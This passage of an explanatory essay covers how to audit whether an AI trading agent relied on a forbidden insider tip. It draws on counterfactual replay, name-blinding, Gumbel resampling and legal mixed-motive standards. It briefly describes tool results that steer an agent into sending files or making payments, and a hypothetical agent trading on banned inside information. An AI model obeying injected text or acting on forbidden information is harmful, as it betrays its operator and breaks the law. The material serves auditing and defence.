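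Changing only the source of information can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented identical false claims either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points less often when the claims appeared as their own thoughts. In the LING case, an agent that obeys the ban should buy after reading the news in a newspaper and ignore the same news from Sally. If it buys equally often in both cases, the ban has had no visible effect.

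He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, developed the version that keeps the facts. They wanted to know whether an agent calls a tool because of the user's request or because some text it has read is steering it. For a proposed call *c*, they define the control effect as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | *H*) − log *p*(*c* | *H*⁰)

Here *H* is the agent's actual context. *H*⁰ is an ideal version in which the tool results keep their facts but have lost their power to steer. He and colleagues approximate it by having a language model rewrite the tool results in up to three ways:

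- It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences.
- It turns direct address into reports, so an instruction to send a file becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone should send it.
- It weakens justifications, such as a claim that a payment is necessary to complete the task.

The software usually doesn't have access to these probabilities, so it has the agent choose again from the rewritten context. The original call survives if the new response contains the same call with the same details. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

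The test leaves the agent's past actions unchanged. When He and colleagues considered letting the second run proceed freely, they saw that small, harmless differences in planning would build up until the two runs were no longer comparable. Keeping past actions fixed avoids this, but it also keeps the agent's note and its plan to buy LING, both of which came from the tip. The test therefore measures how strongly the tool results influence the agent at one step, not their effect on the whole run.

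Rewriting the email is also the wrong test for most forbidden information. The rewritten email would still report the merger, so an agent that bought LING because of the merger would probably buy it again. The rewriting could even make a purchase more likely, because it turns Sally's instruction not to trade into a report that trading is not allowed. The test would be useful if she had urged the agent to buy and an investigator wanted to separate the effect of her urging from the effect of the news.

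### When removal takes away too much

Deleting every sentence that mentions LING would remove the market tool's public analysis as well as Sally's tip. The agent would then be unlikely to buy LING because it wouldn't know about the company, and the fall in purchases would look like proof that it had relied on the tip, even if it hadn't.

This problem is hard to avoid when the forbidden information is in the model's memory, because the usual remedy is to hide the names that prompt the model to recall it. In the procedure from *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026), the investigator replaces each name with a code such as "Company_042", uses the same code everywhere, shuffles the rows and gives the model the data in a new session. The investigator then compares the results with those from a version with real names. Other details, such as market value combined with sector, can still identify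 a company, so the investigator may have to rescale or drop them.

Cuccarese had a model pick the 20 best-value stocks in the S&P 500 from financial data. Hiding the company names changed 30% to 40% of the picks. Some of that may be ordinary variation, since two lists made with the names visible would probably differ too. As with any replay, the comparison needs a baseline, which here is a second run with the names visible.

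Brilli and Georgila (2026) show in *Identity or Evidence?* how difficult such a result can be to interpret. They gave files of mainly genetic evidence on 286 gene-disease pairs to Claude Opus 5, which had to predict whether a drug programme for each pair had advanced beyond phase 2 clinical trials. The model was right 78.3% of the time with the names visible and 53.1% with codes in their place. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 52.1%.

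The model may have remembered the outcomes. When Brilli and Georgila removed the files and asked the model what the record showed, it was right on 83.6% of the 238 pairs it answered. But the codes also hid what each gene does and what kind of disease was involved, which a scientist would legitimately consider, so the 25-point drop could reflect the loss of that information as well as the loss of remembered outcomes.

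They tried to restore the legitimate part by describing each gene's function without naming it. The descriptions preserved the meaning but also made the genes identifiable. A model asked to name the genes got 114 of 120 right from the descriptions, compared with 2 of 72 from the coded versions.

Deleting the evidence instead of the names raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6%. Deletion also shortened the prompt and changed its format, so the increase doesn't show that the model had ignored the evidence. The model was also less accurate with a file about another pair, or one with scrambled numbers, than with no file.

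Two further checks by Brilli and Georgila are worth copying. In the first, they added to the file an artificial line that gave the right answer 95% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.2%, so the model could use decisive evidence when it had some. In the second, they hid names in 96 questions about research papers. With the relevant passage intact, the model scored 99.0% with or without names, so hiding names is not harmful in itself, at least when the remaining text is enough to answer the question. With the passage fully blacked out, the model scored 53.1% with names and 39.6% without.

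### A procedure for an auditor

An auditor who suspects that an agent used a tip in a particular trade could proceed as follows:

1. **Secure the log.** It should contain the full context before every action, every tool call and result, and the model version and sampling settings. It should also contain the agent's notes, files and account balances, with times, and the state of any random number generators. The operator has to record all this during the run, because much of it can't be recovered later. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the auditor has to restart before that reasoning began.
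2. **Find where the tip entered.** Search the context, the notes and any shared memory for the earliest copy. Sensitivity labels make this easier if the operator uses them.
3. **Choose the outcome.** Restarted runs may reach the order at a different step or never reach it, so count the change in the LING holding by the end of the day, as well as whether the agent bought.
4. **Rebuild the situation in a simulation.** Restart just before the tip arrived. The simulated tools must answer new searches with data from that day, and must not send real orders or reveal that the merger went ahead.
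5. **Test the restoration.** Carry out the recorded actions again and compare every tool result with the log. Report the share that match and explain the rest.
6. **Run the unchanged version.** Let the tip arrive as it did and have the agent decide everything afterwards afresh. These runs are the baseline, whatever happened in the recorded one.
7. **Run the altered versions.** Use neutral text of the same length in one and a false twin in another. Alternate them with the unchanged runs on the same system, so that a change in the provider's software affects all of them equally.
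8. **Look for leaks.** Check the altered runs for anything the agent could have known only from the tip. If a second message about the merger arrives later in the day, replace that too and start again.
9. **Check that the agent can still trade.** In a further set of runs, announce the merger publicly. If the agent doesn't buy even then, a lack of purchases in the other versions proves little.
10. **Do enough runs.** Fix the number in advance from the smallest effect that would matter. A few dozen runs of each version can reveal a very large effect, but a small one takes hundreds or thousands.

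If the auditor also needs to know when the agent committed to its decision, resampling the run from later steps will help locate that point. Restarting at the order itself is worth adding only if someone asks about the tip's direct effect. In that case, the auditor should have the agent write new notes and a new plan without the tip, rather than edit the old ones by hand.

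## When the agent might have done the same anyway

Even careful reruns may not settle whether an agent legally broke the ban. Suppose an auditor finds that the trading agent buys LING in 95% of runs with Sally's tip and in 70% without it. The tip makes a purchase more likely, but the agent usually buys without it too. The legal answer then depends on how far a lawful reason excuses a forbidden one, and on what the two percentages imply about the purchase the agent actually made.

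### Four standards for mixed motives

Lawyers call this a problem of mixed motives. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, compared how American courts deal with it in fields from tax to employment. He estimates that one could define more than a thousand different standards, but he finds only four in wide use:

- Any part: the defendant loses if the forbidden motive played any role. A company that pays an agent to find tenants for its housing commits a crime if it also pays, even slightly, for patients whose treatment Medicare funds.
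- Primary reason: the defendant loses if the forbidden motive was stronger than the lawful one. Courts apply this when a legislature redraws electoral districts both to weaken minority voters and to protect sitting members.
- But-for cause: the defendant loses if it would not have acted without the forbidden motive. A public school that wants to silence a teacher may still fire him if it would have done so anyway for making obscene gestures at students.
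- Sole reason: the defendant loses only if it had no lawful motive. Congress may not end convicts' social security benefits purely to punish them, but even a small budgetary reason saves the law.

Verstein measures each motive on a scale where 1 is just enough to make someone act. Let *a* be the strength of the agent's public reasons for buying LING and *b* the strength of the tip. With some invented values, the standards give these results:

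| *a* | *b* | Any part (*b* > 0) | Primary reason (*b* > *a*) | But-for cause (*a* < 1) | Sole reason (*a* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | breach | breach | breach | breach |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | breach | no breach | breach | no breach |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | breach | breach | no breach | no breach |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | breach | no breach | no breach | no breach |

The two middle rows show that neither the primary-reason standard nor the but-for standard is always stricter. A weak tip can be a minor reason for a purchase the agent wouldn't have made without it, and a strong tip can be the main reason for a purchase the agent would have made anyway for public reasons.

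### Verstein's case for the primary-reason test

No court has adopted the primary-reason test for insider trading, but *Mixed Motives Insider Trading* (Verstein, 2021) argues that courts should. Verstein's starting principle is that two traders who differ only in whether they know forbidden information should expect the same profits, because people would seek out secrets if insiders earned more and take burdensome steps to avoid hearing them if insiders earned less. One of his examples is an investigation of the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which involved 11,260 hours of watching its shops. Under the awareness rule, a single confidential remark from an employee could stop investors from trading on that work.

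He tests the principle with a simple model. A share price is about to rise, and a trader has a lawful reason and a tip, each of which favours buying or selling. The tip is right 80% of the time. A correct trade earns $100, a wrong one loses $100, and not trading earns nothing. Some traders, such as executives who need cash, have personal reasons that are right only half the time. Others have done research that is right 80% of the time. Their average profits are:

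| Rule | Trader with personal reasons | Trader with research |
|---|---|---|
| Trader takes no account of the tip | $0 | $60 |
| But-for test | $20 | $68 |
| Awareness rule | −$10 | $8 |
| Primary-reason test | $0 | $38 |

(A summary table in the article gives −$10 for the researcher under the awareness rule, but the detailed calculation gives $8.)

Insiders still profit under the but-for test because they can cancel a planned sale after hearing good news. Under the awareness rule, as Verstein models it, they can trade only against the tip, even though the tip is usually right. Under the primary-reason test, they trade only when their lawful reason outweighs the tip, and always in the direction that reason favors. Because a need for cash is unrelated to where the price is going, these trades are right as often as they are wrong.

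The result for executives follows from the model's structure and would hold with different dollar amounts. The case for the primary-reason test is weaker for researchers, for whom it misses the target by $22, while the but-for test misses by $8. Verstein replies that the sizes of these errors depend on assumptions nobody can easily check. He also thinks it safer to pay insiders too little than too much, because funds could otherwise specialise in pairing illegal tips with lawful excuses. That is reasonable, but the trading agent works for an investment firm and trades on research, so it belongs to the group for which his model least supports the primary-reason test.

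Verstein suggests that a jury could compare the strength of two motives by imagining a tip with the opposite content and asking whether the trader would still have traded. If so, the lawful reason was stronger. An operator can run this as a twin test on an AI agent by having Sally report that the merger has collapsed.

The method has two weaknesses. News of a collapse may be weaker than news of a merger. And an agent that needs a fairly strong case before it buys may hold even when its public reasons outweigh the opposite tip. With public reasons of 1.2 and an opposite tip of −0.5, the total of 0.7 is not enough for a purchase.

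The Iowa Law Review published two replies among its *Volume 107, Response Pieces* (2021). One, by Miller, defends the awareness rule. The other, Zachary Gubler's *Why Mixed Motives Shouldn't Really Matter in Insider Trading Law*, challenges the need to consider mixed motives at all. Trading law can perhaps do without motives because a trader, unlike a lender, can abstain. If a lender refuses an applicant because of both race and a poor credit record, a court has to decide how to treat the combination.

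### Two reasons that are each enough

Discrimination law has struggled for decades with decisions that had both a forbidden reason and a permitted one. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* (Bavli, 2020) gives the example of an employer who sets out to promote a man and passes over a woman named Lisa, who is also far less qualified than the man who is promoted. Under the but-for test, her sex did not cause the decision, because the employer would have promoted the same person even if Lisa had been male.

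The same reasoning also rules out the lawful reason as a cause. If the employer's prejudice was enough by itself, then Lisa's weaker qualifications were not a but-for cause either, and the decision appears to have had no cause at all. The same puzzle arose with the two copies of the merger tip, where an investigator who deleted either copy alone saw no effect. Verstein (2018), in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, calls the wide acceptance of the but-for standard "the most important failure" in this area of law.

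American courts often resort to asking whether discrimination was a "motivating factor". Bavli objects that this is vague and lets a jury find against an employer without any causal link. He prefers the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. A factor passes if some set of the conditions that actually existed was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been without that factor.

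Suppose Sally's tip, the manager's demand for profits and the cash in the account were together enough to make the agent buy LING, but the demand and the cash would not have been enough without the tip. The tip is then a cause of the purchase, even if a public recommendation would have worked equally well in its place. By the same reasoning, the recommendation is also a cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal account of actual causation. In their 2005 version, an event can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in suitably altered circumstances. Without the recommendation, the purchase would have depended on the tip, so the tip counts as a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision lets the investigator hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under that rule, the tip and the recommendation are a cause only together, and each is part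 of that cause.

Holding facts fixed is useful when a backup would have produced the same result. Say the tip leads the agent to buy LING at noon, and a scheduled program would have bought the same shares at three o'clock if the agent hadn't. Under the but-for test, the tip isn't a cause, since the firm would have owned the shares by evening anyway. Under Halpern's definition, an investigator keeps the fact that the program bought nothing, removes the tip, and finds no purchase, so the tip was a cause. An operator can run this test in a replay by switching the program off both with and without the tip.

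The result of the NESS test can depend on how someone divides the evidence. In the last row of the table of motives, the public reasons have a strength of 1.5 and the tip only 0.3. If the public reasons count as a single block, they are enough on their own and the tip is not a cause. But if they consist of three items with strengths of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, the two weaker items need the tip to reach 1, so it becomes a cause. With enough small items, the NESS test comes close to the any-part standard.

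These tests also do not show which of two sufficient reasons the agent acted on in a particular run. Determining that requires evidence about the steps between the information and the order.

### The chance that one purchase needed the tip

Verstein's scale treats a decision as settled once the reasons are strong enough, which does not fit a model that chooses partly at random. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity, which suits this case. Given that the tip arrived and the agent bought, it is the probability that the agent would not have bought without the tip.

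Imagine 100 possible runs, each with its own fixed random draws, and suppose someone could see what each would do with the tip and without it. With the tip, 95 end in a purchase, and without it, 70 do. The number that end in a purchase both ways can't be more than 70. It also can't be less than 65, because only five runs hold with the tip, so at most five of the 70 purchases without it can come from those runs. The two extremes look like this:

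| What the run would do | As few purchases as possible need the tip | As many as possible need it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy with or without the tip | 70 | 65 |
| Buy only with the tip | 25 | 30 |
| Buy only without the tip | 0 | 5 |
| Hold either way | 5 | 0 |

Of the 95 purchases with the tip, then, between 25 and 30 needed it. The probability of necessity lies between 25/95 and 30/95, or about 26% and 32%. If *p*₁ is the purchase rate with the tip and *p*₀ the rate without it, the general formula is

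max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. The bounds themselves depend on three conditions:

- The recorded purchase came from the same process as the test runs, with the same context, model and settings.
- Nothing that made the tip more likely to arrive also made a purchase more likely. The auditor satisfies this by restarting from one fixed point and deciding which runs receive the tip.
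- The two rates are exact. If they came from 100 runs each, the lower bound could be anywhere from about 16% to 36%.

If we also assume that the tip never stops a purchase the agent would otherwise have made, the probability is exactly the lower bound, 26%. Epidemiologists make a similar assumption, that exposure to a poison never protects anyone. The assumption is doubtful here, because the warning in Sally's email could prevent some purchases.

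Courts have often used a related rule of thumb in cases about harmful exposures, holding the defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubles the risk. An increase that large guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%. Sally's tip multiplies the purchase rate by only 1.36. In the earlier example of an agent that bought in 75% of runs with the tip and 20% without it, the rate nearly quadruples, and at least 73% of the purchases made with the tip would not have happened without it.

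However, a result below two doesn't prove the opposite. Suppose the agent buys in half of the runs with the tip and in half of the runs without it. A removal test would show no effect, but the bounds run from 0% to 100%. The tip may have done nothing, or it may have reversed every decision, causing as many purchases as it prevented.

An auditor can often narrow the range with facts settled before the tip arrived. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes calculating bounds separately for different groups and then averaging them. In a study of 192 breast cancer patients, this lowered the upper bound on a related probability from 23.7% to 16.8%.

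For the trading agent, such a fact could be what it had written in its notes that morning. Suppose the notes were sceptical about LING in 20% of runs and favourable in the rest:

| Morning notes | Purchases with the tip | Purchases without the tip | Probability that a purchase needed the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (20% of runs) | 75% | 10% | 87% to 100% |
| Favourable (80% of runs) | 100% | 85% | 15% |
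| All runs | 95% | 70% | 26% to 28% |

The overall range narrows slightly, but the auditor also knows which notes the agent wrote on the day of the trade. If the notes were sceptical, the agent almost certainly would not have made the purchase without the tip. An auditor who restarts the agent after it has written the notes will see only the rates for runs with that kind of notes, so the choice of starting point can decide the case.

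### Replaying one run with the same random numbers

A bolder approach is to ask what the recorded run would have done without the tip, given the same luck. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this by separating a model's scores from its random draws. For each possible token *i*, the sampler draws a number *g*ᵢ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the token with the highest value of

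*z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* the temperature. Over many draws, this gives exactly the same probabilities as the usual random method. But now the investigator can change the context, recalculate the scores, keep every *g*ᵢ and see which token wins. If nobody saved the random numbers, the investigator can draw sets of them that fit the recorded text and repeat the calculation for each set.

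Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study edits to a model rather than to its prompt. They found that edits meant to change how a model handled gender also changed unrelated text, a side effect that would be hard to see by comparing fresh samples.

When the only options are buying and holding, this method gives a probability of necessity of 26%. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains the property responsible, counterfactual stability, which means that the sampler keeps the original choice unless another option's odds against it have improved. If the tip raises the odds of buying, adding it never turns a purchase into a hold, so the result always equals the lower bound.

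Other ways of handling the random numbers fit the observed purchase rates equally well and give different answers:

| Relation between the random draws with and without the tip | Agent that buys in 95% and 70% of runs | Agent that buys in 50% either way |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel draws | 26% | 0% |
| Independent draws | 30% | 50% |
| Draws that favour buying with the tip favour holding without it | 32% | 100% |

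Rerunning the agent, however many times, cannot show which row is right, because every row predicts the same purchase rates. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the Gumbel method as simple and consistent with a long tradition in research on human choice. Those reasons make it a sensible convention, but they are not evidence about how the model works.

An operator who saved the sampling code and its random numbers could use them to rerun the agent without the tip. Even then, the decision might change only because the agent's reasoning was a different length. If the agent writes three fewer words before deciding, the random number that originally helped choose "buy" may now help choose a different word. It is hard to see why a firm's liability should depend on such an accident.

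Reusing the random draws for individual tokens can also mislead when a token's meaning changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. When the bear is replaced by a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. The token method makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its original choice was cautious. The same problem would arise with a trading agent that chooses from a numbered menu if removing the tip reordered the options.

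Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action, such as whether it was cautious. In tests on games, short biographies and online comments, their results stayed closer to the meaning of the original actions. But someone has to choose the categories of meaning, and closeness to the original is not evidence that the agent would have acted that way. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses recovered noise to rewrite student essays, makes closeness to the original an adjustable setting. This is useful for generating examples, but an investigator who adjusted the setting would in effect be choosing the verdict.

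### How the standards judge the same agent

For the agent that buys in 95% of runs with the tip and 70% without it, the four standards lead to different verdicts:

| Standard | What the auditor checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any part | whether the tip makes a purchase more likely | probably a breach |
| Primary reason | whether the agent still buys after the opposite tip | depends on a further test |
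| But-for cause | whether this purchase more likely than not needed the tip | no breach (26% to 32%) |
| Sole reason | whether the agent had a lawful reason to buy | no breach |

The any-part verdict is only probable because the tip may have played no role in this run.

The primary-reason standard is the hardest to apply to these figures. By a simple count, the public reasons look stronger than the tip, since at least 65 of every 95 purchases did not need it. But the tip has the larger effect on the log-odds scale, where the public reasons raise the log odds of a purchase by 0.85 from even odds and the tip adds another 2.10. If news of a collapsed merger lowered the log odds by the same 2.10, the agent would buy in only about 22% of runs, and the tip would be the primary reason under Verstein's version of the test. If the agent still bought in most runs after the bad news, the primary reason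 would be the public information. The auditor has to run this test because the two original percentages don't show which reason was primary.

The but-for verdict has a different problem. If a firm's agents make 1,000 such purchases, between about 263 and 316 of them would not have happened without a forbidden tip, but any given one probably would have. A court that judged each trade separately would therefore clear them all, and the firm would keep the profits. The British defence would have the same result, because the firm could show for each trade that its agent would probably have bought anyway.

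Verstein mentions liability in proportion to the strength of the forbidden motive as a possible remedy, but leaves it for others to develop. A firm might then give up 26% to 32% of its profits from these trades. Such a remedy is unusual for a human trader, because a court could only guess the trader's probabilities, but an operator can measure an agent's.

### Research written after the tip

A lawful reason is now very easy to produce. In *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, Axelrod and Engelmyer describe a trader who receives inside information, asks an AI system about the company, and gets a detailed analysis that supports buying. The trader buys and later says that the analysis was the reason. They think this explanation could create reasonable doubt in courts that require proof that the trader used the inside information. It would help very little in courts where knowing possession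 is enough.

They acknowledge that a trader could have done much the same with Google searches ten years ago. A trader could also argue that the analysis combined many small facts, none of which was material inside information by itself. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and several well-known defendants, including Raj Rajaratnam, have argued it without success.

The order of events matters, and in this example the tip comes before the question. If the trader would not have asked about LING without the tip, there would have been no analysis and no purchase, so the tip was a but-for cause even if the analysis came entirely from public sources. The analysis isn't an independent reason, because the tip led to it. Ross Frankel's research on American Brands had a similar weakness, since he asked for it only after his first purchase.

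An analysis from before the tip is much better evidence. So is one that would have existed anyway, such as a report the firm's software writes on every large company each morning. Even then, a court would want to know whether the trader normally acts on such reports. If the trader ignored the last 50 recommendations and followed the 51st an hour after a tip, the report does little to explain the trade.

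Investigators should also look for reports that the trader threw away. If an AI system recommends buying a given stock half the time, a trader who asks five times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable report. The query log would show the repeated requests. An investigator can also submit the same question many times, and ask it about similar companies. If the system recommends buying nearly all of them, its report doesn't explain why the trader chose LING.

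This kind of defence also tests one of Verstein's arguments for the primary-reason test. He thinks the test discourages false excuses, because the excuse has to be a stronger reason for the trade than the tip. His example is Martha Stewart, who sold her shares in the drug company ImClone after a tip, before news that would cut their price by about 90%. She said she had planned to sell if the price fell below $60. She was not convicted of insider trading, and Verstein assumes only for the sake of argument that using the tip would have been illegal. He says a modest plan like hers might be enough to excuse the sale under a but-for test, but under the primary-reason test it could hardly outweigh the prospect of losing 90%.

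AI weakens the argument somewhat by making impressive excuses easier to produce, but doesn't defeat it. A long report on public information still gives a trader less reason to buy than reliable news of a merger does.

When the trader is an AI agent, an operator can test whether the research was independent by restarting the run from just before the tip. Suppose the agent looks into LING in 80% of runs with the tip and 5% without it. The tip then accounts for most of the research, regardless of what the research found. If the agent wrote the analysis with Sally's email in its context, the email could have shaped the analysis, as the professor's hint shaped the reasoning in the experiments by Macar and colleagues. A separate copy that had never seen the email could write an analysis less influenced by it, but if the first agent asked for that analysis because of the tip, the purchase would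 still depend on the tip.
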